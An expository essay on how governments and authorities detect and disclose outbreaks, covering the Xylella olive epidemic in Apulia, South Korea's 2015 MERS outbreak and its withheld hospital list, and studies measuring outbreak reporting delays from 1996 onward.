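Infected olive trees look healthy for about two years on average, according to Donato Boscia of Italy's National Research Council (CNR), who has studied the outbreak since 2013 (DeAndreis, *More than 400 Olive Trees Infected as Xylella Outbreak Grows in Puglia*). Laboratory tests can detect an infection earlier, but only from about the third month. If inspectors had felled only the trees that were visibly dying, insects would have kept picking up the bacterium from infected trees nearby that were still green.

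An EU decision of May 2015 required the authorities to remove all olive trees and other host plants within 100 metres of an infected one, regardless of their health. A circle of that radius covers 3.1 hectares. Local groves had about 100 olive trees per hectare, so one positive test could lead to the removal of about 300 trees, including the neighbours'. Since 2014, EU rules had required anyone who suspected the bacterium to report it within ten days, but a grower who did so put all those trees at risk.

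In Lecce province, at the southern end of Apulia, the bacterium was already too widespread to eradicate, and the authorities could choose to contain it instead. Containment required them to fell only infected trees, and only in certain places, such as a 20-kilometre strip along the edge of the infected zone.

### Five years without a diagnosis

Growers had noticed similar symptoms as early as 2008. The cause went unidentified for another five years, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding it. The only earlier study of *Xylella* in olives came from California, where researchers had infected olive plants but had not reproduced the damage seen in the groves.

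By October 2013 the disease covered 8,000 to 10,000 hectares, an area with up to a million olive trees. *Progress towards Sustainable Control of Xylella fastidiosa subsp. pauca in Olive Groves* says eradication was doubtful even then. The region adopted emergency measures on 29 October, and in February 2014 the Commission banned the movement of plants for planting out of Lecce province. *A Decade after the Outbreak of Xylella fastidiosa subsp. pauca in Apulia* reports that the known infected area had nearly tripled by December 2014, though some of the increase probably came from better searching.

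In 2015 Italy used emergency powers to speed up the felling. Impagine's *Xylella* describes two plans named after the special commissioner in charge, Giuseppe Silletti, a colonel in the state forestry corps.

### The case against felling

Opponents argued that scientists had found a bacterium in dying trees and assumed it was killing them. Fungi can also dry out olive branches, and some trees that tested positive were still green and bearing fruit. An article in Rivista di Agraria, an Italian farming magazine, said officials had falsely blamed the bacterium for the decline.

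Critics kept making this case for years. In a memorandum to the Italian parliament, published by the Camera dei deputati (2024), a geographer denied that infection always kills a tree and that every dried-out olive tree has *Xylella*. She also called the widely quoted figure of 21 million dead trees unfounded. Her objection to the figure was reasonable, since DeAndreis gives 21 million as an estimate of the trees affected, while *A Decade after the Outbreak* puts the number killed at about 4 million.

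Many opponents also distrusted the research institutes. The CNR had identified the bacterium and was studying the disease, and critics suspected that research money influenced its advice. Scientists disagreed in public. The Accademia dei Lincei (2016), Italy's national science academy, said it could not understand the rift between researchers in Bari and Lecce, which some attributed to competition for funds. Growers who heard experts contradict each other had some reason to wait before cutting down their trees.

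Many owners also valued their trees for more than the oil. Apulia keeps a register of "monumental" olives, some centuries old, and attaches a numbered tag to each. In 2024 Rivista di Agraria complained that about 160 healthy, productive monumental olives near Monopoli faced felling only because they stood close to an infected tree.

Compensation could not replace such a tree, and owners could not be sure of receiving any. The EU decision that ordered the felling did not set up a compensation scheme. The EU court later held that this did not rule out a right to compensation, but owners had to obtain the money from the Italian authorities. Salentolive24 (2019) reported that by August 2019 farmers had been without income for six years.

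### Prosecutors and courts

On 11 December 2015 the Commission formally warned Italy that it was failing to remove infected trees. A week later, prosecutors in Lecce ordered the seizure of all the trees due for felling. AFP's *EU Commission can order Italy to fell diseased olive trees* (2016) reports the prosecutors' argument that nobody had proved a clear link between the bacterium and the trees drying out.

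The prosecutors also placed ten people under investigation, including Silletti, regional officials and researchers. The suspected offences included spreading a plant disease, falsifying official documents and destroying natural beauty, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Some of the suspicion concerned a workshop in Bari in 2010, where scientists had trained others to identify *Xylella*. *Network analysis reveals why Xylella fastidiosa will persist in Europe* says the bacterium most likely came from Central America.

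Defenders of the CNR scientists found the accusation contradictory. According to Arpae, an Italian regional environment agency, they argued that the prosecutors seemed to believe both that the bacterium was harmless and native to the area and that the scientists knew this. If so, the scientists had no reason to spread it.

Owners had meanwhile challenged the felling of healthy-looking trees before an administrative court in Rome. The court suspended the felling orders and in January 2016 asked the EU court whether the 100-metre rule was valid. On 9 June the EU court upheld the rule, finding that the Commission could require the removal of plants without symptoms as a precaution and that this was proportionate to the danger.

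The prosecutors ended their seizure on 25 July 2016. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2016), they released 2,223 trees and said these were no longer at risk because the state of emergency was over. The Commission sent Italy another formal warning the same day.

The criminal case in Lecce closed in 2019 without a trial. Leading plant nurseries then went ahead with a civil claim, according to the local news site daBitonto. In a separate inquiry in Bari, the prosecutor asked to close the case, and several complainants objected. Opponents of felling correctly pointed out that closing a case did not settle why the trees were dying, because investigators had not been trying to find out. By then, however, experiments had mostly answered that question.

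### Infecting healthy olives on purpose

*Isolation and pathogenicity of Xylella fastidiosa* (Saponari, Boscia and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the bacterium caused the disease. The team sampled 58 diseased trees from different outbreaks, detected *Xylella* in all of them and grew it in the laboratory from 51. This showed a strong association, but a microbe can also colonise trees that are dying for another reason.

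The researchers then pricked healthy young olive plants with a needle through a drop of the cultured bacterium. They began these trials between October 2014 and May 2015 and followed the plants for up to 24 months. They pricked control plants in the same way through a drop of sterile liquid. In another trial, they grafted cuttings from a diseased tree onto healthy seedlings.

| Trial | Infected plants | Result | Controls |
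|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, from December 2014 | 10 of each of four olive varieties | After 24 months, drying in 6 of 7 Cellina di Nardò, 6 of 7 Leccino, 5 of 7 Frantoio and 2 of 7 Coratina | No symptoms |
| Net tunnel, from October 2014 | 10 of each of the same varieties | No clear symptoms | No symptoms |
| Larger Cellina di Nardò plants | 14 | Drying in all 14, starting after 8 to 10 months | No symptoms in 10 plants |
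| Grafting | 10 with infected cuttings | None survived 16 months | 5 with clean cuttings kept growing |

The greenhouse results after 24 months cover seven plants of each variety because the researchers had cut up the other three for testing. They also recovered living bacteria from infected plants. This completed Koch's postulates, the standard test of whether a microbe causes a disease. The test requires researchers to find the microbe in diseased hosts, grow it on its own, produce the disease by infecting healthy hosts with it, and recover it from them.

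Plants in the net tunnel stayed free of symptoms under outdoor temperatures, but the bacterium had spread through only a few of them, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens once infection is established. The differences between varieties also matched what growers saw. Cellina di Nardò suffered most in the greenhouse and was among the worst affected in the groves.

The first greenhouse plants began to wilt 12 months after inoculation, in about December 2015, the month the prosecutors seized the trees. It was still reasonable then to doubt that *Xylella* was killing the olives. On 31 March 2016 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on plant health, published an opinion confirming the link. Italy later told the EU court that this opinion had dispelled the uncertainty. After that it was no longer reasonable to doubt that the bacterium could cause the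 disease, but the seizure lasted almost four more months. The full greenhouse results appeared in December 2017.

Some narrower questions remained open. *Xylella fastidiosa subsp. pauca, Neofusicoccum spp. and the Decline of Olive Trees* (Scortichini, Manetti and colleagues, 2023) considered how the bacterium might interact with fungi that also cause dieback. A fungus may well have hastened the death of some trees, but an infected tree could still be a source of infection for its neighbours.

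Even in 2015, doubt about the cause was a weak reason to stop all felling. Felling was irreversible, but delay could also do permanent harm by using up months in which the bacterium might have been contained. British officials had used uncertainty about BSE to avoid a warning, and opponents of felling in Apulia used uncertainty about the cause to argue against it, though most growers had no means of resolving that uncertainty themselves.

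### Months between a positive test and felling

Thai ministers could protect exports by denying that chickens had bird flu, but the outbreak in Apulia was already public, so a grove owner there could only save his trees for a while by objecting to the felling. Each year's delay gave him another harvest, and a healthy-looking tree might turn out not to be infected. Most of the benefit of felling went to growers further north. Delay was also safer than secretly selling a sick animal, because it was often legal and many people admired it.

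The EU court's 2019 judgment is the source for most of the measured delays. The eight-week figure and the example of fast removal come from the Commission, which had sued Italy. Italy did not dispute that felling took several months.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First signs of decline to identification of the bacterium | About five years |
| Positive test to notice of felling | About eight weeks |
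| Positive test to felling in the 20-kilometre strip | Several months, sometimes more than a year |
| Prosecutors' block, after a judge confirmed it | 210 days |
| Positive test to felling where authorities acted fast | Less than a week |

In the survey for 2016, inspectors found 886 infected trees in the strip. On 14 September 2017, 191 of them were still standing, at least three and a half months after the survey ended.

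Officials had to notify the owner before felling a tree, but many owners had died or moved away. Officials could not fell a tree without identifying its owner, and an objection from the owner delayed felling. The court rejected these difficulties as an excuse. Italy could have used faster emergency procedures, as it had in 2015, and removal was still slow after the prosecutors' order ended.

The authorities caused some of the delay by inspecting at the wrong time. The survey for 2016 began in August and ended in May 2017, when the insects were already flying, so officials could not remove all the infected trees before the next season of spread. In a 2015 audit, the Commission had also found very little inspection in the area around Lecce province.

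### What slow felling cost

Most of the insects can travel up to 100 metres in 12 days, according to the Commission. Some could therefore have carried the bacterium well outside the 100-metre circle within eight weeks of a positive test. A Commission audit found that over 90 percent of the infected trees in the 2016 survey stood near trees that the authorities had been slow to remove after they tested positive in 2015.

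This suggests that slow felling helped the disease spread, but the figure probably overstates how much. Inspectors looked hardest near known infections, and because the bacterium can go unnoticed for two years, some of the neighbouring trees may already have been infected in 2015.

*Diffusible Signal Factors and Xylella fastidiosa* cites estimates that the disease advanced by about 10 or 20 kilometres a year. At a steady pace, it would have moved 6 to 12 kilometres during the 210-day block. Felling would have prevented only part of that spread. The Commission said the disease had spread more than 40 kilometres by 2015, so much of the damage came before the prosecutors acted.

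The Commission also asked the court to find that Italy had persistently failed to prevent the spread of the bacterium. The court upheld the complaints about slow felling and badly timed surveys, but rejected this one. It held that the spread did not in itself prove such a failure, because at least some of it might have had other causes.

Delay probably made little difference around Lecce, where the affected area already contained as many as a million trees before anyone knew the cause. It may have mattered much more in the provinces of Brindisi and Taranto to the north, where outbreaks were newer. Growers in Lecce suffered severe losses in any case. The province's olive oil production fell by 73 percent in the latest year, according to an analysis by the farmers' association Coldiretti, reported by Salentolive24.

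### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

In August 2020 the EU halved the felling radius to 50 metres, which reduces the number of trees at risk of felling around each infected one from about 300 to about 80. ANSA's *Xylella alle porte di Bari* (2020) reports that Coldiretti objected, citing research that the insect can travel 400 metres in a season. The smaller radius is easier for owners to accept but more likely to miss infected trees.

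The bacterium has since appeared far to the north, with no known infections in between. Olive Oil Times' *New Xylella Fastidiosa Infections Identified in Puglia* reports that officials were inspecting motorway service areas and suspected that infected insects had travelled on lorries. In January 2026, after sampling about 16,000 plants, inspectors found one infected olive tree at Bitonto, about a kilometre from Bari airport. The regional government said it had also identified the owners of the surrounding land so that it could act without delay, according to AndriaViva's *Xylella in agro di Bitonto* (2026).

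Three outbreaks in central and northern Apulia, at Giovinazzo, Bisceglie and Minervino Murge, now seem to be under control. Local residents had reported suspicious trees, and the authorities found only a few infections at first. All 42,026 plant samples from the 2025 and 2026 campaigns tested negative. Boscia told DeAndreis that these areas could be declared free of the bacterium in about a year.

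The outbreak on the Gargano peninsula, nearly 300 kilometres north of where researchers first found the bacterium, has gone much worse. Inspectors found 47 infected olives there in October 2025, and by autumn 2026 the count had passed 400. Boscia found trees with fairly clear symptoms in Street View images taken two or three years before the discovery. Because symptoms take time to appear, he thinks the bacterium arrived at least five or six years ago, and he doubts that eradication will succeed.

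EFSA is consulting on a new draft risk assessment ahead of a review of the EU rules. According to Olive Oil Times' *Oltre 400 ulivi infetti mentre l’epidemia di Xylella si diffonde in Puglia*, the draft indicates that removing only the trees known to be infected is often not enough to end an established outbreak, and that a wider removal radius could improve the odds. Officials in the Italian region of Calabria have already chosen an 80-metre radius for an outbreak at Taurianova, which they discovered because residents reported sick trees.

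## MERS in South Korea, 2015

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a lung disease that has killed about 40 percent of its known patients outside South Korea. Its coronavirus, which Zaki found in Jeddah in 2012, probably spreads to people from camels. Like Italy with *Xylella*, South Korea was quick to announce its outbreak, reporting the first case on 20 May 2015, the day a laboratory confirmed it. But for 18 days the government did not publish the list of hospitals where patients had been.

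South Korea had an elected government, a free press and laboratories that could identify the virus in about a day, so neither censorship nor a lack of equipment explains why the government withheld the names of hospitals with MERS cases.

### Why the hospital's name mattered

People with MERS mostly infect others in hospitals, and the risk within households is reportedly low, according to *Epidemiological investigation of the 119th confirmed Middle East Respiratory Syndrome coronavirus case*. Hospital spread accounted for more than 60 percent of cases in a large 2014 outbreak in Jeddah, as *MERS coronavirus* reports.

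Conditions in South Korean hospitals made it unusually easy for the virus to spread. Emergency rooms were crowded, relatives often stayed on the ward to nurse patients, and people unhappy with one hospital could go to another. *Hospital Outbreaks of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome, Daejeon, South Korea, 2015* describes 25 new cases in two hospitals after one infected patient arrived. On the affected wards, 12.3 percent of the other patients and 22.5 percent of the caregivers caught the virus.

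Knowing only that MERS was in the country was therefore of little use to someone with a cough. If people had known which hospitals were affected, they could have avoided them, and recent visitors could have watched for a fever. A doctor elsewhere could have isolated a patient with pneumonia on learning that he had just come from one of those hospitals.

### The first patient

The first patient was a 68-year-old businessman who felt well when he flew home from the Middle East on 4 May but developed a fever a week later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2015) traced his movements as part of an investigation by the national disease agency, the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), and described them in *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak*.

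| Dates in May | Where he sought treatment | Contacts traced there |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | A clinic in Asan | 4 |
| 15 to 17 | Pyeongtaek St. Mary's Hospital, in a two-bed room | 672 |
| 17 | 365 Clinic, Seoul | 39 |
| 17, then 18 to 20 | Samsung Medical Center, Seoul | 23 |

With four people at his workplace, he had 742 known contacts, and he infected 28 of them.

Doctors at the first three places the patient visited did not suspect MERS. One of them, who caught the virus himself, later said he had never heard of it. The KCDC had trained quarantine stations and local governments for an outbreak but had done much less to prepare ordinary clinics for travellers who fell ill after returning home. The patient did not mention his trip at first, and when staff at Samsung Medical Center asked, he told them only about Bahrain, though he had also been to Saudi Arabia. He and his family knew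 nothing about MERS, so this was a delay in detection, not concealment.

The doctor in charge at Samsung Medical Center asked the KCDC for a test on 19 May, according to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases*. Korean newspapers reported that the hospital had first asked a day earlier, and that officials had hesitated because Bahrain had no known cases.

### Eighteen days without a list

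The first patient infected 28 people, all before being diagnosed, so publishing the hospitals' names would have been too late to protect them but could have protected the people they met afterwards.

The KCDC relied on finding each contact itself. Noh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) write in *Effect of Information Disclosure Policy on Control of Infectious Disease* that its definition of a close contact was unclear and did not match WHO's. Park and colleagues found that the agency did not quarantine contacts thoroughly. Three of the 28 went on to other hospitals and infected more than five people each. One of them, known as patient 14, had caught the virus at Pyeongtaek St. Mary's and spent 27 to 29 May in the emergency room at Samsung Medical Center. The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hospitals with Known MERS Exposure*, a list dated 17 June, attributes 80 patients to that emergency room.

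Hospital names leaked onto social media anyway, mixed with rumours, and volunteers built an online map where users could mark hospitals they believed had MERS patients. Readers had no good way to tell which entries were right. Late on 4 June, Seoul's mayor Park Won-soon, an opposition politician, announced that an infected doctor from Samsung Medical Center had attended gatherings with more than 1,500 people. The doctor disputed the mayor's account, and the health minister criticised the announcement.

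The government named Pyeongtaek St. Mary's the next day. On 7 June the acting prime minister, Choi Kyung-hwan, named all 24 affected hospitals, saying he wanted to ensure public safety, as *S. Korea identifies 24 MERS-affected hospitals* (2015) reports. Officials gave the wrong location for one Seoul clinic. A press digest by the activist group People's Solidarity for Social Progress (2015) says the government began naming hospitals because it could not contain the virus by tracing a rapidly growing number of contacts.

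The outbreak infected 186 people, 38 of whom died. *Worry experienced during the 2015 Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS) pandemic* reports that 82 of those infected were hospital patients, 65 were relatives or visitors and 39 were hospital workers, and that the authorities quarantined 16,752 people. Nearly half of the cases were diagnosed at Samsung Medical Center, according to the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani.

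The share of patients who caught the virus in a hospital that the government had not yet named can only be estimated, but the timing of diagnoses suggests it was roughly three quarters. Laboratories had confirmed 138 cases by 13 June. Most of these patients had caught the virus before the government published its list of hospitals, because the median time from infection to symptoms in Daejeon was about six days and a test took another two or three.

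### The case for keeping the names secret

According to *COVID-19 Pandemic, Transparency, and “Polidemic” in the Republic of Korea* (Kang and Lee, 2021), the government said it withheld the names to avoid unnecessary public fear and harm to the hospitals. Both reasons have some merit. A hospital with two MERS patients also treats hundreds of people for other illnesses, and someone with chest pain who stays away out of fear may die of a heart attack.

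Another argument for secrecy is that it keeps hospitals willing to look for the disease. If patients avoid a hospital known to have treated MERS, the hospital will be tempted to send a feverish traveller elsewhere without testing him. South Korea found its first case only because a hospital tested the patient.

Secrecy did not prevent fear. Noh and colleagues cite a news report that hospital use had fallen by up to half since 20 May. Because people did not know which hospitals to avoid, hospitals without cases lost patients too. In a survey cited by Kang and Lee, about seven in ten people said they did not trust the government's response.

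After the government published the list, patients could avoid the hospitals named on it. By 22 July, large hospitals that had treated no MERS patients were almost back to normal, according to People's Solidarity for Social Progress (2015). This is only weak evidence that disclosure helped them, because there had been no new cases for 17 days and patients would have been returning anyway. The named hospitals did suffer, and Samsung Medical Center resumed normal operations only in late July. But it had closed wards because of infections, and would have had to close them even if the list had been kept secret.

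It is harder to check whether disclosure made hospitals turn away suspected cases, because refusals leave little record. But this risk is a better reason to compensate hospitals than to keep information secret, since secrecy also made it harder for emergency staff to recognise infectious patients.

Distrust continued after the outbreak ended. In June 2015, WHO's director-general said that sequencing had found no genetic changes that would make the virus spread more easily between people. When researchers reported variations in the Korean strain in January 2016, *WHO suspected of lying about MERS mutation* (Jung, 2016) raised the possibility that WHO's investigators had lied. The two findings are compatible, because a virus can change without becoming more contagious.

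### Did naming the hospitals slow the outbreak?

Noh and colleagues tried to measure the effect of disclosure using daily confirmed cases from 20 May to 5 July. They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend before an event and another after it, and dated the disclosure to 5 June. Their model also included the number of people in quarantine eight days earlier.

Before disclosure, the daily case count rose by 0.316 each day. It jumped by 9.6 at disclosure, and the slope then changed by −0.699, so the count fell by about 0.38 each day (0.316 − 0.699 = −0.383). The researchers concluded that disclosure had been critical to preventing further infections.

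The timing does not fit this conclusion well. An infection prevented on 5 June by the naming of a hospital would otherwise have appeared in the figures about eight or nine days later, around 13 or 14 June. But confirmed cases peaked on 7 June, at 23, so the first week of the decline must have had another cause. The most plausible one is earlier quarantine or the natural end of the large cluster from Samsung's emergency room. Disclosure may still have helped from mid-June.

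There was also no comparison group, and the model left out other measures that began at about the same time. The government sent more staff, hospitals screened people arriving at emergency rooms, and the public washed their hands more. Noh and colleagues acknowledge this. Even the rise before disclosure is uncertain. They describe it as highly significant in the text, but their table gives a p-value of 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

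The study estimates what happened after the government named the hospitals, but not how naming them sooner would have changed the outbreak. *Estimating and modelling the transmissibility of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome CoronaVirus* is slightly more relevant to that question. In its model, faster diagnosis and self-protection by an informed public both reduce spread, but the model does not include the disclosure of hospital names.

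Patient 14's case gives a rough upper limit on the benefit of early disclosure. If the government had named Pyeongtaek St. Mary's on 21 May, he or the emergency staff might have suspected MERS when he arrived at another hospital six days later. That could have prevented most of the 80 or so infections at the second hospital, which made up more than 40 percent of the national total. It might also have changed nothing if he had not seen the news or nobody had asked him where he had been. Still, the possible benefit was very large compared with the downside of publishing one name, which is a stronger argument for early disclosure than the regression.

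### The state audit

President Park Geun-hye replaced the health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, on 4 August. Critics had blamed him for withholding the names, according to a Reuters report summarised by the health policy organisation KFF.

Between 10 September and 29 October, the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, examined the response at parliament's request. It published its findings on 14 January 2016 (summarised in People's Solidarity for Social Progress, 2016). The auditors identified 39 problems. They found that officials had underestimated MERS despite repeated advice from experts, drawn up faulty guidelines and investigated the first cases poorly. They attributed the large-scale spread to delays in measures such as naming hospitals, and to weak controls at Samsung Medical Center after patient 14's visit.

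The board asked for 16 officials to be disciplined, nine of them with suspension or worse, and told the health minister not to let an infection spread again by delaying such information. It recommended dismissing Yang Byung-guk, the head of the KCDC (Lee, 2016, *Respiratory disease expert named new KCDC chief*).

Other reviews agreed that communication had been poor but gave it different weight. According to the study of public worry, a joint mission of Korean and WHO experts blamed the failure of the initial response on a lack of open and timely information. *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV) outbreak in South Korea, 2015* (Kim and Tandi, 2016) lists poor government communication as one of seven main causes, alongside late diagnosis and inadequate infection control in hospitals. The second explanation seems more accurate, because although secrecy made the outbreak worse,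 the virus had already reached several hospitals before there was any information to withhold.

The case is also weak evidence on whether democracies report faster than autocracies on average. But it shows how elections and a free press can shorten the time a government withholds information, since a mayor and thousands of internet users could contradict the ministry without going to prison. Jiang Yanyong had much less protection when he wrote his letter about SARS.

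### Paying the hospitals

South Korea changed its Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act after the outbreak. Noh and colleagues write that from 6 January 2016 the KCDC had the power to publish lists of affected medical facilities automatically. The government also raised the agency's head to the rank of vice-minister.

Hospitals could claim compensation for wards they had closed, but Samsung Medical Center had to wait more than five years for it. After auditors criticised the hospital for handing over its list of patient 14's contacts late, the health ministry fined its operator 8.06 million won (about $7,000), which was trivial for a hospital of that size. The ministry also withheld 60.7 billion won (about $50 million) in compensation, about 7,500 times the fine.

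This arrangement resembles the livestock schemes that pay only farmers who report promptly. It gives a hospital a strong reason to cooperate, provided officials can establish who caused a delay. The courts disagreed with the ministry on this point. Cho's *MERS Delayed Response Responsibility Lies with Ministry of Health, Not Samsung Hospital* reports that in January 2020 the Seoul High Court upheld a ruling that cancelled the fine and ordered the payment, and faulted the ministry for entering the contact list late. Asia Economy's *Samsung Seoul Hospital Receives 60.7 Billion KRW Compensation for MERS Losses* reports that the ministry decided to pay in November 2020, through a committee it had set up for losses from COVID-19.

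The hospital that recognised the country's first case spent years in dispute over its losses, so other hospitals could reasonably doubt that they would be paid in time to keep their wards running.

### Publishing patients' movements

The next MERS case, in September 2018, was an easier test of the new approach. The patient went straight from the airport to Samsung Medical Center, which isolated him, and he infected nobody. Two days after the diagnosis, the KCDC published his movements and the results of its contact tracing in *Interim Results of Epi Investigation on MERS-CoV Patient Movement and Contacts Tracing* (2018).

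In 2020 the authorities used the same law against COVID-19 on a far larger scale. They published the places patients had visited, often by texting everyone nearby, so people could work out whether they needed a test. Parliament tightened the law after the first wave. Kang and Lee report that people who refused examination or treatment could then face up to a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won, about $9,000.

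Publishing so much detail shifted some of the harm of disclosure from hospitals to patients. Early in 2020, some notices gave a patient's age, sex and movements so precisely that neighbours or colleagues could recognise the person, and the health authorities later told local governments to publish less. People who expect their movements to be made public have a reason to avoid testing, much as hospitals that fear losing business have a reason not to offer it. In 2015 the public had mostly needed a list of affected hospitals, which the government could have published without identifying any patients.

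## Measured reporting delays, 1996 to 2026

SARS, bird flu and MERS are well documented partly because governments handled them badly, so they are a poor guide to how long reporting usually takes. To find the typical delay, researchers have collected dates for hundreds of outbreaks.

### How researchers date an outbreak

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues. They took outbreaks from WHO's Disease Outbreak News bulletin and searched ProMED, GPHIN and HealthMap for earlier traces of each one. They left out single cases, seasonal diseases, foodborne outbreaks and diseases found only in animals. This left 347 outbreaks with a known start date, more than half of them in Africa. Cholera accounted for 93, and yellow fever and H5 bird flu for 39 each.

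In this study, an outbreak starts with the first recorded symptoms or visit to a doctor. Its discovery is the earliest of a long list of events, including a hospital visit, a laboratory result, an official alert or a published report. Public communication is the first announcement or report from any source.

These definitions matter when using the measured delays to look for concealment. A hospital visit can count as discovery even if the doctor suspects nothing unusual, so the measured time to discovery may be shorter than the detection delay. A ProMED post counts as public communication even if the government is still denying the outbreak.

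The study includes only outbreaks that reached WHO's bulletin, so, like the comparisons of ProMED with official reports, it misses any that a government hid successfully. *Data quality and timeliness of outbreak reporting system* reports 2,087 outbreaks of nine diseases or syndromes in the national records of Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam between 2010 and 2015. That is six times as many as Kluberg and colleagues used for the whole world over 19 years, which suggests how selective the bulletin is. Many of the diseases on the national lists were familiar ones such as dengue and food poisoning, and typical delays ranged from 1 to 15 days.

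Delay estimates also leave out outbreaks with missing dates. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (2020) covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 but assesses time to detection for only 184. If health services that keep poor records are also slow to notice disease, the remaining outbreaks make detection look faster than it was.

### From first symptom to public report

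Kluberg and colleagues found that the median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to public communication, 36 days to laboratory confirmation and 49 days to a notice in WHO's bulletin. The public therefore often heard of an outbreak before a laboratory had confirmed the cause.

The researchers estimate that the discovery delay shrank by 5.5 percent a year and the communication delay by 2.5 percent. These figures come from hazard ratios, which here compare the daily chance of an event from one year to the next. A ratio of 1.055 means that the daily chance of discovering an outbreak was 5.5 percent higher than a year earlier. Over 18 years, the daily chance of discovery rose to about 2.6 times its initial level, and the daily chance of public communication to about 1.6 times.

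One would expect this difference if new technology helped people notice outbreaks but did not change officials' reasons for keeping quiet. However, the method may explain part of it. The team searched Google and the medical literature for missing start and discovery dates, which Chan's team had not done, but did not search for dates of public communication. Recent outbreaks leave more traces online, so the extra search could have exaggerated the improvement in discovery.

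Progress also seems to have slowed. Chan and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, had found that discovery improved by 7.3 percent a year and communication by 6.2 percent. But very long delays became rarer. Until 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year took more than 102 days to discover, and afterwards none did. Communication delays of more than 117 days fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

### Before and after the 2005 regulations

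Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after 15 June 2007, when the revised International Health Regulations took effect. The hazard ratio for discovery was 1.84, which they describe as an 84 percent reduction in delay. The reduction was probably closer to 46 percent, because if the daily chance of discovery is constant and rises 1.84-fold, the average wait falls to 1/1.84, or 54 percent, of its former length. The ratio for public communication was 1.18, which was not statistically significant.

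The faster discovery is weak evidence that the regulations worked, because delays were shrinking throughout the period. If outbreaks occurred at an even rate, the average one after June 2007 came about nine and a half years later than the average one before it. Over that time, the trend of 5.5 percent a year would alone produce a ratio of about 1.66. When the researchers tried other dividing dates, they found the largest difference at June 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Early preparation or alarm over SARS could explain this, as with ProMED's shrinking lead.

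For public communication, the existing trend alone would give a ratio of about 1.26, slightly more than the researchers found. There is therefore no sign that the regulations sped up public warnings beyond this trend. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.49, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Democracies and autocracies

To compare political systems, Kluberg and colleagues used the Polity index, which rates governments from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to 10 for a full democracy. They sorted outbreaks into four groups by the country's score in the year of the outbreak. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

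| Polity score | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 (most democratic) | 17 (10 to 23.3) | 23 (17 to 30) |
| 1 to 7 | 23.5 (15 to 32) | 32 (26 to 48) |
| −2 to 0 | 35 (22.3 to 51) | 47 (33 to 64) |
| −10 to −3 (least democratic) | 10 (4 to 22) | 32.5 (22.3 to 44.5) |

Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across the groups of countries, and the table is much weaker evidence that less democratic countries conceal outbreaks than it seems. The difference between the median times to discovery and to public communication rises steadily as countries become less democratic, from 6 days to 8.5, 12 and 22.5. The least democratic countries therefore appear to have discovered outbreaks first and then kept them quiet for three weeks, which would fit China's conduct during SARS.

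Subtracting one median from another does not give the typical time between discovery and communication. Suppose a country discovers three outbreaks on days 1, 10 and 40 and announces them on days 30, 12 and 41. The median is 10 days for discovery and 30 for communication, a difference of 20. But the country waited 29, 2 and 1 days, so its median wait was 2 days.

The groups also had different outbreaks in different places. WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China and Vietnam, had a median of 5 days to discovery and 19 to communication, compared with 27 and 43 in Africa. China and Vietnam are one-party states that have had many human cases of H5N1. That disease usually puts people in hospital within days, which can count as discovery, and doctors may then need weeks to identify it. The least democratic countries could therefore show quick discovery and slow communication without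 hiding anything. The confidence intervals for the least and most democratic groups also overlap on both measures.

McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, examined press freedom directly, using 318 of the outbreaks Chan's team had collected. In their model, the first public report has a probability p of appearing on a given day, so the expected delay is (1 − p)/p days. Countries with a freer press and more internet users had a higher p. The expected delay was more than a month in a country with no internet users and one day where 75 in 100 people were online.

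The internet was probably only partly responsible for the shorter delays. Internet use grew almost everywhere during the period and was highest in rich countries, and the model did not include the year. The model also linked higher health spending to slightly longer delays, though the spending is unlikely to have caused them. Its expected delay for China in 2003 was 13.3 days, but the first public warning of SARS took 86 days, so an average across ordinary outbreaks is a poor guide to delays in the outbreaks that governments most want to hide.

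The longer gaps that Tsai and colleagues found in freer countries do not contradict this, because each gap is only the time from ProMED's report of an outbreak to WHO's. Tsai and colleagues also could not account for communications infrastructure.

### Testing for unwillingness

*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues, as Malani and Laxminarayan do, that governments hide outbreaks because other countries cannot credibly promise to respond leniently. About a quarter of countries imposed trade or travel barriers in response to swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014.

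In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop used data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 to test whether delays come from a lack of surveillance capacity or a lack of political will. She found evidence that both delay reporting, and concluded that building up surveillance may not be enough unless countries also lose less by reporting.

The conclusion is plausible and consistent with the African meningitis data, in which more countries reported cases once reporting brought vaccine. But motives are not recorded in such datasets. Researchers have to infer them from circumstances, such as how much trade a country could lose, that can also affect delays in other ways. A busy trading country, for example, may have better laboratories and may also import more disease. Successfully hidden outbreaks are missing here too, which probably makes unwillingness to report look less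 important than it is. Nor can an average effect show whether a particular government was protecting its exports or waiting for a test result.

*Analysing WAHIS Animal Health Immediate Notifications to Understand Global Reporting Trends* covers the animal disease notifications that countries sent to the World Organisation for Animal Health from 2005 to 2021. Some events took more than 60 days to confirm or report, and the researchers could not tell why. They suggest filing errors, inattention, remote farms and a lack of money as possible causes.

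### The 7-1-7 target

Lack of capacity alone can cause a long delay. Doctors in Guinea did not diagnose the first cases of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and several months passed before the government recognised it. According to Kluberg and colleagues, this gave the virus time to spread to the capital, Conakry.

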